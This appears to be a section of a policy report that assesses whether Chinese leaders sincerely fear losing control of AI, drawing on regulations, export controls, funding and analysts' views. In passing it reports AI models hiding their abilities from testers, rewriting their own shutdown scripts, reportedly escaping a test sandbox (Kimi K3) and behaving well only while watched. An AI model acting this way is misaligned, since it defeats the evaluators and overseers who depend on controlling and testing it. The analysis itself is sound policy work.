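The February 2025 revision of the national emergency plan has more authority than TC260's frameworks, because officials have to act on it. Wagner and Zhou saw it as a precedent for the monitoring and warning systems that Xi asked the Politburo for two months later. But an emergency plan is also useful against many AI accidents unrelated to loss of control, such as the failure of a hospital's software. Any competent government would want one, and writing one takes little effort. Regular drills with AI developers, or an agency with the power to disconnect a data centre, would be stronger evidence that China's leaders take loss of control seriously.

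The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched the same month, is weaker evidence that the leadership worries about losing control of AI. It brings together existing institutes and has no power over companies. It also gives foreign safety institutes a Chinese counterpart, which is useful for diplomacy whether or not the leadership is worried.

China still has no general law on AI. The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 included submitting a draft to the legislature, but in 2025 it dropped the item in favour of broader work on legislation for AI's "healthy development". Xi called for laws in July 2026. *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated news digest by AiSeek that draws on Bloomberg, reports that in early November officials spoke of planned legislation and of safety standards covering AI from development to deployment. The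 digest gives no timetable, and its second-hand summary of a plan is weak evidence.

China's government might be sincerely worried about AI and still have few rules so far because of how it regulates new technology. In a DigiChina forum on the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang explains the plan's term "trigger-based regulation". Regulators let a new technology develop, then step in quickly once concrete risks appear, often after the problems have become visible and politically awkward. Zhang thinks Beijing has treated generative AI this way.

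That makes the absence of a costly measure weaker evidence against the leaders' statements than the 43 percent in the worked example indicates. Waiting for a trigger makes sense when a technology causes small accidents before large ones, but it makes less sense when a model hides its abilities from testers, which is one of the cases that TC260's own drafters describe.

### Rules for AI agents

The measures on agents come closest to a binding rule against loss of control. The Standard reported that in May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" among the security risks of agents. The policy requires developers to get better at detecting an agent's improper behaviour, intervening, blocking it and recovering afterwards. Users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and keep the final say.

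For the welfare agent, this could mean that a clerk approves every large payment and the city can reverse mistaken payments. Such steps cost money and remove some of the benefit of using an agent. They would also help against hackers and ordinary software faults, so a government with no fear of runaway AI might take them too. Still, they apply to what the system does as well as what it says.

China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety, and how much developers will have to spend depends on what it requires. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world. A duty to "improve" is hard to enforce, but a standard could specify how quickly an agent must stop and who checks. If the final text includes tests like that and regulators keep non-compliant agents off the market, the standard would be the sort of costly measure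 described in the worked example.

Officials have at least identified the right problem. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, called for particular vigilance against frontier models that break out of sealed test environments and attack real systems.

The CAC's July initiative on agents, released around the World AI Conference, concerns global governance. In DigiChina's forum on the conference, DigiChina editor Johanna Costigan points to the initiative's section on "respecting diverse governance models". That principle protects each government's freedom to regulate as it likes. It places few demands on Chinese developers, and the initiative is best read with China's other diplomatic proposals from that week.

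### Export controls in the name of human control

On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to China's export-control list. Companies have a month to comment on the draft, but they must already register exports of the listed technologies, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). No earlier revision of the list came with such an interim requirement. Unlike the safety frameworks, this measure had legal force from its first day.

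ChinaTalk's analysts describe three thresholds, any one of which would bring a large model under the rules:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it, about five times as many as for the largest Chinese models to date.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Four Chinese models had passed that mark.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance, usage or safety.

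*China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a narrower rule that applies to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information that could harm national security if it leaked. Under either description, the rule could become expensive. Running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, and Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

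A ministry spokesperson said that the controls would help "ensure that AI remains under human control", and also mentioned outsiders' attacks on critical infrastructure. ChinaTalk's analysts list the controls on frontier models among those that seem mainly meant to protect intellectual property. The details support this reading, because the rules cover transfers to foreigners. A company would need permission to sell its technology abroad or pass into foreign ownership, as the start-up Manus nearly did when Meta tried to buy it, but no export rule would be broken if a model escaped from a Chinese laboratory and stayed on Chinese servers.

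The export controls could reduce the risk a little by limiting how many copies of a powerful model exist beyond its developer's reach. But the ministry exempts technology that is already public and promises easier procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's analysts also think the draft gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the rules become final, which is the opposite of what a safety regulator would want. A government that cared only about keeping its technology at home would have issued much the same draft. The controls, whatever they cost, therefore add little evidence that Chinese leaders sincerely fear losing control of AI.

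### Where the money goes

Beijing has put far more effort into spreading AI than into restraining it. In the AI Plus plan of August 2025, the government aims for 70 percent adoption of AI products and agents in 2027, 90 percent in 2030, and use everywhere by 2035. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, treats these figures as guidance for officials and companies on where to direct their efforts, not as quotas. Even so, the 2027 goal leaves little time to finish the mandatory standard for agents and test products against it before most of the country is using those products.

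The Five-Year Plan has the same emphasis. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. According to the analyst Paul Triolo, the drafters want national computing clusters, public purchasing of computing services and more AI in industry and government. They also cautiously support research into more general AI, in a phrase that Costigan translates as the "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI". She notes that the government's 2026 work report does not mention general-purpose AI.

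Reported funding for China's technology companies is large. Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report that Beijing planned up to 500 billion yuan (about 60 billion euros) in additional subsidies for semiconductor companies. Triolo puts bank loans to small and medium technology firms at 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, although that figure covers all technology and loans are not subsidies. TC260's frameworks include no budget for research on keeping AI under control, and Xi announced none in Shanghai.

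The gap between spending on chips and spending on safety is weaker evidence against the leaders' sincerity than it looks. Chip factories are extremely expensive, while safety research needs mostly skilled people and computing time. One percent of the reported chip subsidy would be 5 billion yuan, enough to fund a great deal of safety research. A government can also want AI everywhere and fear losing control of it, just as it can build nuclear power stations and fear a meltdown. Cases where these two aims conflict are better evidence of whether leaders mean what they say.

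TC260's drafters acknowledge that users can strip out an open-source model's safeguards and that no single update can repair every copy. Beijing has nonetheless kept supporting open release, which wins Chinese companies users abroad. It has not yet made companies delay releases over the risk of uncontrolled copies, as it did in 2023 over the risk of uncontrolled speech.

### Who tests Chinese models for loss of control?

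Some Chinese researchers do run the relevant tests. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institute, tested leading models for self-replication, strategic deception and other dangers. Most models stayed in the "green zone" on those two, but some reasoning models reached the "yellow zone", which calls for closer controls. None crossed the laboratory's red lines. The study shows that the institute takes strict loss of control seriously enough to measure it, though it does not require any company to run such tests.

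Chinese companies disclose less. In its AI Safety Index of December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in the D range, along with Meta and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic got a C+. The index depends heavily on what companies publish, and Chinese companies may do safety work for regulators that outsiders never see. Sheehan and Singer judged that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one.

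A more concrete case came in August 2026, when researchers said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Reuters. Kimi K3 was a Chinese model that anyone could download, and its reported behaviour was what Wang Lihong warned about a few weeks later. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters, which mentioned no action by Chinese regulators.

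### Schaefer's forecast after four months

In July, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China concluded from Xi's Shanghai speech that China would tighten its regulation of AI. In the "immediate future", she wrote, this would most likely mean more testing of models' capabilities before release and "stricter rules on what Chinese AI providers can release".

Schaefer's prediction about testing had only partly come true by mid-November. Officials were drafting a standard for agents and building a benchmark they had begun before the speech. Framework 3.0 recommends repeated testing by companies, outsiders and regulators. These steps are in line with the prediction, but no new compulsory test of a model's capabilities before release in China had come into force.

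Schaefer was more accurate about release rules, though the restriction came from an unexpected source, the export controls. These limit what companies may send abroad but not what they release at home, and registration is already compulsory. Schaefer also wrote that Xi was not ready to give up open-source AI, and the promise of automatic licences supports this.

Four months is a short time for a Chinese mandatory standard, so the forecast may still come true in full. Under the rules in mid-November, a model could apparently pass every test required for release in China without anyone checking whether it would stop when ordered to.

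## Why do some Western analysts see real concern?

Some Western analysts believe that Chinese leaders sincerely fear losing control of AI, even though China's binding rules barely address that risk. The analysts base this view mainly on how the leaders' language has changed and on who has been advising them.

Sheehan (2024) made the fullest early case for real concern in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, which saw "mounting evidence" that China shared foreign scientists' concerns about extreme risks. That same month, August 2024, *The Economist* asked whether Xi was an "AI doomer", slang for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk took up the argument after the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI, and in 2026 MIRI published three versions of a memo on Chinese statements.

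These writers have different aims. Sheehan wanted to know whether Chinese scientists and officials were worried, while MIRI set out to show their "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". A government can be worried and still refuse to coordinate, or offer to coordinate for reasons other than worry.

### Andrew Yao and the scientists who advise the Party

Sheehan traces the concern to a few of China's leading computer scientists, who began to discuss AI safety in public around 2020. Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo in 2018, co-wrote a 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence. He and his co-authors argued that a system that improved itself until it far surpassed human abilities would lead to catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures.

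Andrew Yao has probably done the most to make such worries respectable. Born in China, he spent thirty years at top American universities and won the Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computer science, before returning in 2004 to a post at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Graduates of his highly selective programme there, the Yao Class, have founded leading AI start-ups. In October 2023 he joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and others in writing a paper warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction. They called on large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

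According to Sheehan, senior academics often have a stronger voice in Chinese policy than in American policy, because they fill the government's advisory bodies and company executives are less eager to shape public debate. Xue Lan, another author of the 2023 paper, chaired the science ministry's expert committee behind the 2021 ethics guidelines. The guidelines' line on human control reappeared in Xi's 2023 Initiative, which is the clearest example of an expert's wording in one of Xi's own proposals.

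ChinaTalk's contributor again saw the scientists' influence in Xi's April 2025 call for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Shortly before, at an AI summit in Paris, the new China AI Safety and Development Association had circulated documents that mentioned "early warning thresholds" for AI systems posing catastrophic or existential risks. Xue, one of the association's leaders, had lectured the Politburo three times, most recently in 2019 on emergency management. His involvement may partly explain the resemblance, but warning and response are also common terms in disaster planning.

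Another of Xue's phrases seems to have changed meaning by the time Xi used it. Xue was the lead author of a report that called AI safety a "global public good", because every country benefits when one reduces a risk that crosses borders. Xi called AI itself a potential "international public good", in a passage about sharing the technology with poorer countries. If the phrase did come from Xue, Xi's drafters dropped the point about safety.

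Xi has also sent Yao a personal letter of high praise, which ChinaTalk's contributor sees as a hopeful sign. But Yao has trained many of China's best computer scientists, and Xi could admire that without sharing Yao's fears.

Access to the Politburo may prove little, since the Party picks its lecturers and checks what they will say. ChinaTalk's contributor concedes that the experts are there to deliver what Xi expects. That makes it less likely that they persuaded him, but it makes his choice of experts more informative. Both men who have lectured the Politburo on AI had spoken publicly about its dangers, and the contributor considers them closer to Hinton and Bengio, who warn of catastrophe, than to Yann LeCun, who does not. Their shared concern could still be a coincidence, as both were eminent for other work. The scientists also disagree about how urgent the problem is. At the World AI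 Conference in July 2024, Yao argued for an urgent shift of research towards safety, while Gao described human-level AI as a distant possibility.

### Do more specific words mean more worry?

Official language has become more specific. The leadership asked for "controllable" AI in 2017, and by September 2026 TC260, the standards committee, was describing models that rewrite their own shutdown scripts. ChinaTalk's contributor thought Xi's April 2025 remarks were already much more specific than the Third Plenum's call for AI safety oversight the year before. People who have a particular failure in mind usually describe it more exactly than people repeating a slogan, so the trend is some evidence that officials are paying attention.

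However, the leaders' own statements are less specific than the scholars'. MIRI's memo, updated in October 2026, lists thirteen pieces of evidence, from Xi's Shanghai speech to a panel discussion with US Senator Bernie Sanders. Every explicit mention of extinction or existential risk in the memo comes from a scholar, such as Yao or Yi Zeng. The officials it quotes speak of human control, a runaway horse or the need for global rules.

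Successive versions of the memo also show how easily a reader can make a vague sentence more definite. MIRI's April 2026 version opened with Ding Xuexiang's "gray rhino". In July MIRI put Xi's new speech first and wrote that he had "warned that AI could escape human control". By October the memo had only "warned", followed by the quotation. The later wording is safer, because Xi never specified what might escape from whom. But the July and October versions both omit the middle of the passage, including the clause on how far regulation should go.

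MIRI has a stake in whether Chinese leaders' concern is real. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, a plan that cannot succeed if Beijing has no interest in it. The quotations in MIRI's memo are genuine, and the memo is open about its purpose, but it doesn't show how often Chinese officials say the opposite.

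TC260's drafters would have been less likely to publish those examples if their superiors at the internet regulator thought the danger was imaginary. The change in wording is therefore decent evidence of concern among the officials and engineers who write technical guidance, though much weaker evidence about Xi's own views.

### What the Party tells its own officials

In 2024, Sheehan gave little weight to what China said abroad. China had sent a vice-minister to Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI, but the declaration required nothing new of its signatories. Chinese officials also feared being excluded from any international system for governing AI, and attending the summit kept them in the discussions.

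He was more impressed by the Third Plenum resolution of July 2024, which the Party wrote for its own officials. He thought its clause on AI safety had nothing to do with censorship, because it appears alongside public hazards, well apart from the measure on generative AI.

Two later Party texts treated AI risk differently. The official explainer listed AI's effects on jobs, privacy and international relations but did not mention the extreme risks that worry safety researchers. An opinion article in the *People's Daily* came closer to addressing those risks, calling for "frontier safety technology" and for safe, controllable general-purpose large models. Sheehan called this a mixed picture and said outsiders would have to see what the government did next.

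Later texts have strengthened his case, above all Xi's January 2026 speech to the Politburo. Its reference to "loss of control" is hard to explain as a message to foreigners.

However, domestic texts do not reliably show what leaders privately believe, because Party drafters know that foreign specialists translate the important ones. The longest recent warning to Chinese officials, by the security minister Chen Yixin, lists six risks from AI without describing a system that stops obeying its operators. If Xi's speech is evidence of concern because of its domestic audience, Chen's article is evidence against it for the same reason.

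### A ruling party's fear for its own power

A more cynical argument is that Chinese leaders are sincere because they want to protect the Party's power, whether or not they care about humanity. The Party insists on leading the army, the courts and the press, and an AI system that nobody could command would be a rival to it. On this view, Beijing would want control of AI even if no foreigner asked for it.

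The most striking support for this view comes from a September 2026 report in the *Los Angeles Times*, in which an unnamed US official said that Chen's article accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government about the growing risks of AI. If the official is right, Chinese leaders say much the same in private as in public, as we would expect if their concern is real.

The remark is hard to evaluate because the Los Angeles Times paraphrased the official and did not say how he or she knew. The official may have seen intelligence reports, talked to Chinese diplomats or formed an impression. President Trump's team was also divided over whether to negotiate with China on AI, so officials on either side had reason to promote their own account of what Beijing feared.

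Chen wrote about hostile people using AI against the Party. The remark supports the claim that Chinese leaders privately think AI endangers their rule, but even if the official was well informed, it is little evidence of whether they expect an AI system to act against everyone. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China made a similar leap in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, when she said Chen had "kind of" addressed existential risks.

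The Party also has more familiar reasons to be nervous about AI. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, writes that fear of mass unemployment has risen steeply in China over two years and, as far as outsiders can tell, has reached senior officials. The Party now worries about the fear itself, because anxious workers may become angry. A leader worried about unemployment would also want AI kept under control, in the broad sense Chinese officials give the word.

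Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, accepts that the Party would dislike an uncontrollable AI that undermined its rule. But he told the *Los Angeles Times* that it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing saw this as an international problem needing a negotiated solution, particularly while it believed it was behind. This is a good objection to MIRI's hopes for an agreement, but it doesn't undermine the claim that the fear is real, because a government can fear something and still prefer to deal with it alone.

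On the Trivium China Podcast, Schaefer says she thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's attitude to releasing open models. But she takes China's handling of COVID-19 as a sign that Beijing would close itself off rather than share what had happened. If she is right, foreigners might see very little evidence of Chinese alarm, even if it were sincere.

### Are Chinese models good enough to be frightening?

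Some analysts link Beijing's attitude to how advanced it thinks Chinese AI is. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Chinese policy has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how the country sees its technology and economy relative to others. A government has more room to think about danger when it feels it is catching up, and will want more speed if it feels left behind.

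Progress in Chinese AI may explain one of the leaders' warnings. ChinaTalk's contributor thinks the success of DeepSeek, the start-up whose models startled foreign competitors in early 2025, was the obvious reason for the Politburo to study AI that April. Xi called the risks "unprecedented" at that session. But Chinese leaders began to speak of human control in 2023, when ChatGPT had just shown how far behind their companies were. Their earlier statements look more like a response to a worldwide debate than to progress at home.

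Chinese models may not have been very close to the frontier in 2026 either. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year consistently put them behind American models, whatever Washington believed about China catching up. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks". *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a 2026 column in The Korea Times, quotes him and calls accelerating the race the wrong answer.

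Xu's remark supports the idea that people worry more about machines they have seen misbehave, though it is almost the opposite of a safety argument. China's lag behind the United States matters less here than it seems, because a Chinese model that is months behind may still be capable enough to deceive a tester. In a DeepSeek paper cited in the same column, the company's founder Liang Wenfeng and his co-authors warn that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". Moonshot's Kimi K3 had reportedly got around the limits of a test environment that summer.

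Concordia AI's annual report on AI safety in China, as cited in a Jewish World Review column, found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of frontier models rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. Scientists have their own reasons for publishing, so the increase doesn't show that China's leaders are concerned. But it makes it less likely that the concern is confined to the few well-known figures who attend international meetings.

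### Kyle Chan on the American incidents

Kyle Chan told the Los Angeles Times in September 2026 that China was increasingly concerned about loss of control and was closely watching American incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. Chinese regulators' warnings that month about models that break out of test environments support his account. But the attack cannot explain what Xi said about loss of control. He spoke to the Politburo in January, and OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026) dates the discovery that its agents were probably responsible to 20 July, three days after Xi's Shanghai speech. The incident seems to have given Chinese regulators a concrete example of a risk the leadership had already named.

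Beijing could also have been watching American AI accidents because they help its diplomats criticize the United States. The Los Angeles Times notes that China publicly emphasizes using AI throughout its economy over frontier research, which lets its diplomats argue that the United States is driving the most dangerous advances. That motive does not explain why TC260 would include such accidents in guidance for Chinese developers, so the framework is better evidence of real concern than a diplomat's speech.

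Chan was more cautious when he wrote on his own. In *China is scared of AI*, an opinion essay for the *New York Times*, Chan (2026) wrote that China generally "doesn't fret as much" about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. He said that Chinese companies are short of computing power and think AI is a long way from rapidly improving itself. He added that policymakers seem to agree and worry more about mass movements, faked videos of leaders, and chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan. He saw "some, limited signs" that Beijing was taking large-scale threats more seriously, starting with cybersecurity.

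The essay and the interview are consistent, because concern can grow but remain small. But someone who read only the interview would think Chan's views are stronger evidence of Chinese alarm than they are.

### Which analysts changed their minds?

Outsiders used to be more certain that Beijing was not thinking about very powerful AI at all. Thompson (2026), who interviewed a dozen specialists that September for *How China Thinks About AI*, recalls that several AI experts had long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that artificial general intelligence is important.

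Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment comes closest to announcing a new assessment. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), he wrote that the recognition of extreme risks was "no longer one-sided". At the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans had brought technical experts to discuss those risks, while the Chinese had brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Singer cited Shanghai AI Lab, whose tests for extreme risks produced results that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, considered similar to his own company's.

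That evidence concerns a laboratory, and Singer was arguing for talks just before a summit. He describes a change in China more than a mistake of his own. Still, a government-backed institute that builds its own tests has done more than repeat a phrase, and Singer had less work of this kind to cite in 2024.

Sheehan's view has changed less than the title of his 2024 article might suggest. He said then that a strong signal of China's seriousness would be a Chinese body like the British and American AI safety institutes, with real power to test advanced models. By mid-2026, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, at least eight ministries, agencies and other state bodies had a stake in the matter, and Beijing still lacked "a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". ChinaTalk's contributor had set a similar test in 2025, writing that "actions,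 not words" would show whether China was serious.

In November, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that China's technology and policy communities, much like Americans, were sceptical of calls for a slowdown but did not reject them, even as officials pushed back. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI had gone a little further in September, telling *The Guardian* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume, as the Greek news site Enikos reported. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the same newspaper that Beijing saw such calls as an attempt to lock in the American lead. Both may be right, since Wagner was talking about the risks of AI and Su about the proposed slowdown.

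Sheehan now trusts conversation more than published statements. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) writes that American officials cannot take their counterparts' word that they treat a risk "very seriously". But he argues that during a dialogue it often becomes clear whether the other side has thought hard about a risk and worked on safeguards against it. A Chinese delegation that could explain how it tests whether a model evades human control would be more convincing than another speech. If the delegation talked only about chips, that would be a reason to doubt the earlier speeches.

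## Why do other analysts see rhetoric, or a different fear?

Some analysts think Chinese leaders talk about keeping AI under human control because doing so appeals to developing countries, gives China a bigger part in writing global rules and might hold the United States back. Others think the leaders are sincerely afraid, but of losing power at home or of foreign attack rather than of AI escaping human control. Evidence for one view can count against the other. For instance, when a security minister tells his own officials that AI threatens the Party, Beijing's warnings are harder to dismiss as only for show.

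### What China gains by sounding worried

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group explains China's incentives in DigiChina's forum on Xi's July speech. She writes that while Chinese AI lagged, decision-makers treated the safety of foundation models (large, general models that companies use to build other products) as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, Beijing wants to lead globally, and a credible leader has to address other countries' worries as well as show off its technology.

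Lu thinks China's leaders have a growing incentive to show that they share the concerns of people such as the more than 200 prominent AI researchers and former heads of state who signed a 2025 appeal for the UN to set binding limits on AI. She thinks this is especially true in markets that matter to the competition between Chinese and American AI.

She still calls Xi's greater emphasis on safety in his July speeches a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" and leaves open whether it is "strategic or opportunistic". She presumably uses "strategic" to mean a lasting policy and "opportunistic" to mean one that Beijing would drop once it stopped being useful. These words don't describe fear, though they don't rule it out.

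Lu's explanation fits July 2026 better than earlier years. Chinese leaders began to call for human control in 2023, when Chinese companies were well behind. MIRI says China has consistently signalled its willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. But a government can want a say in global rules without fearing runaway AI, and in 2017 the State Council asked for little more than international study of "robot alienation". Xi's domestic statements are also harder for Lu to explain. She counts his 8 July speech as part of the shift, but he was addressing China's scientists, not a foreign market.

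### Courting developing countries

Johanna Costigan of DigiChina writes that Beijing is openly recruiting friends "not from the west, but from the far larger rest". She says that officials in Washington will dismiss Xi's lines about respecting other civilizations, but that he was not speaking to them. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks Xi is betting on countries that cannot afford the best American models and do not want to follow rules made by institutions they did not build. The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai would give them an alternative and lead them to use Chinese technology.

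*Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026), a commentary in Australia's The Strategist, calls Beijing's efforts "largely self-serving". It quotes law professor Henry Gao as saying that China wants foreign models, talent, chips and research "because that is what it needs at this stage". By this account, Xi's calls for openness and his complaint about "overstretching the national security concept" are both meant to weaken American restrictions.

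These analysts explain most of the speech well. All of Xi's measurable promises were to developing countries, and 29 governments had signed the new organization's founding agreement the day before he spoke. Their reading fits the sentence on loss of control less well, because governments that want cheap AI and training places are not mainly asking for protection from uncontrolled AI. If Xi had included the sentence to impress foreigners, his Foreign Ministry would have had good reason to put it in its summary of the speech, but the ministry left it out. The summary did include the line about human control, which is more likely to have had a diplomatic purpose.

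### Is Beijing trying to slow the United States?

In September, President Trump called the campaign against AI and data centres a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China", CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports. If he is right that China benefits from American fears about AI, Chinese leaders have a reason to sustain those fears.

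When Dario Amodei appealed for a slowdown that month, the Foreign Ministry complained of "threat narratives", and *China Daily* ran an opinion article calling his letter a "self-serving bid for profit", as Schaefer recalled on the Trivium China Podcast. A government that wanted American companies to stop could have praised Amodei instead. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

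Amodei also wanted democracies to keep their lead, so Beijing had a separate reason to turn him down. But an opportunistic government could have welcomed the part about American restraint and ignored the rest. Xi also hasn't asked anyone to slow down in the statements discussed here. This version of the instrumental view has the least evidence.

Other evidence also suggests that Beijing wants equal standing and fewer restrictions. Lim (2026), a columnist in Singapore, writes in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants "an equal seat" where countries set AI standards. Washington had just tightened its chip controls when Xi again told Trump in November that AI should stay under human control. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times that China needed "to stop this spiral of additional export controls". Xi therefore had a good reason to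 sound cooperative that week, whatever he thought of AI.

### What Chinese officials said behind closed doors

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. His main evidence is the 2024 Geneva meeting, where the Chinese side complained about chip controls.

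Four people who attended the meeting gave a more damaging account in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). They said the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic, almost theoretical. Seven months earlier, Xi had asked the world to ensure that AI always remained under human control, and four months earlier Premier Li Qiang had said much the same at Davos. The best evidence that these early statements were rhetoric is that Chinese officials privately dismissed a danger their leaders had recently raised in public.

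It has limits, though. The sources were all in a position to see the talks fail, and the paper does not name them. The Carnegie Endowment says more mildly that the two sides expected to have different conversations. Diplomats told to get export controls lifted would have steered the meeting that way even if scientists in Beijing were alarmed. The meeting also took place before AI agents had given regulators much to worry about. By May 2026, the *Los Angeles Times* reported, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials in both capitals.

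McGuire argues that China's leaders worry more about falling further behind than about AI's dangers, though he does not claim they are indifferent to every danger. He accepts that both countries would suffer if terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon. He also cites Chinese military strategists who call arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. These arguments concern what China would give up for safety, and a government can sincerely fear a risk yet refuse to give up much to reduce it.

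### Is China racing towards general AI?

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is now a top-priority project for Beijing, and that Beijing sees frontier research and everyday use as supporting each other. He rejects Beijing's portrayal of itself as more interested in using AI than in frontier research.

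Much of his evidence comes from cities and provinces:

- In 2020 Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed a new institute to build "general intelligent agents" with core human cognitive abilities.
- In 2023 the same city promised computing power, data and research money for "exploring new paths toward AGI".
- Inner Mongolia and Anhui held AGI competitions that December. The one in Anhui drew more than 300 project teams, some of which could win provincial subsidies worth millions of dollars.
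- In April 2025 Shanghai listed five subfields of AGI in a call for research projects.

He adds a remark by Wu Yongming, the chief executive of Alibaba, that AGI is a certainty and that superintelligence is the ultimate goal.

Johnson's case is good for local governments, laboratories and companies, but weaker for the central leadership. He concedes that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018, though he thinks Xi's plans "presupposed AGI ambitions". In June 2025 the industry ministry told officials to plan for "general large models", but the Chinese word, *tongyong* (通用), also means "general-purpose", and a general-purpose model may be just a chatbot that isn't built for a particular industry. Johnson himself calls the abilities promoted in the AI Plus plan "AGI-adjacent". The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 supports his case somewhat, because it cautiously mentions pathways towards general-purpose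 AI.

Others think the two countries want different things. In Brookings' podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman discuss why China and the United States chose different strategies. Its summary says America leads in building bigger and more sophisticated models, while China leads in physical AI such as robots. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, Kulacki (2025), the Union of Concerned Scientists' project manager for East Asia, reports that an AI expert from a leading Chinese university rejected the American story of a race to superintelligence. One expert speaking to foreigners proves little, but his view suggests that the policy slogans Johnson collects may not describe what most Chinese engineers are doing.

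If Johnson is right, China is pursuing the kind of AI that safety researchers fear most, and its diplomats could not credibly put all the blame on Washington. Xi's warnings could still be sincere. Amodei also warns of losing control while his company builds some of the world's most capable models. Johnson expects Beijing to keep its frontier research "safe, reliable, and controllable", which he takes to mean shaped by the Party's priorities for internal security and the military. Leaders who believed they could do that would see no contradiction in building advanced AI while fearing the loss of control over it.

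### What copying American models shows

American officials have found evidence that entities linked to China are trying to steal or replicate the most advanced American models. The Los Angeles Times reported this as a sign that China, "behind the rhetoric", ultimately seeks similar capabilities. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs to approach its performance at a fraction of the cost.

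The copying shows insincerity only if we assume that the Chinese government approves of it and that a government that wants powerful AI cannot also fear it. McGuire makes the first assumption when he writes that Beijing is engaged in "an aggressive campaign to steal U.S. AI technology". But according to the Los Angeles Times, the American memo on distillation did not accuse Beijing of endorsing the practice. A start-up that wants to catch up cheaply needs no orders from the state. The second assumption fails here for the same reason it fails for general AI.

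One allegation in the memo does bear on control, namely that developers who distil a model deliberately strip away its security protocols. If this is true, a government worried about losing control of AI would have a reason to stop distillation at home. Schaefer says Beijing has instead begun to argue that banning distillation is an unfair trading practice. That argument is hard to reconcile with deep concern about unsafe models, although Chinese officials could answer that developers can add their own safeguards.

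### Arcesati on loss of control and alignment

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) takes Xi's words seriously but doubts that they refer to what Western researchers fear. In DigiChina's forum, she says *shikong* (loss of control) probably means the risk of AI systems "running afoul". She also thinks Xi's mention of "inherent" risks may show some worry about flaws in how models are designed. But she writes that it isn't clear from his speech or other policy signals that China's leaders are concerned about "alignment risks".

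Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intended. A misaligned system can be dangerous even when no hacker or criminal is involved, and it may behave well during tests because it has learned to detect that it is being tested. Misalignment is narrower than *shikong*, which also covers an agent that breaks down or falls into the wrong hands.

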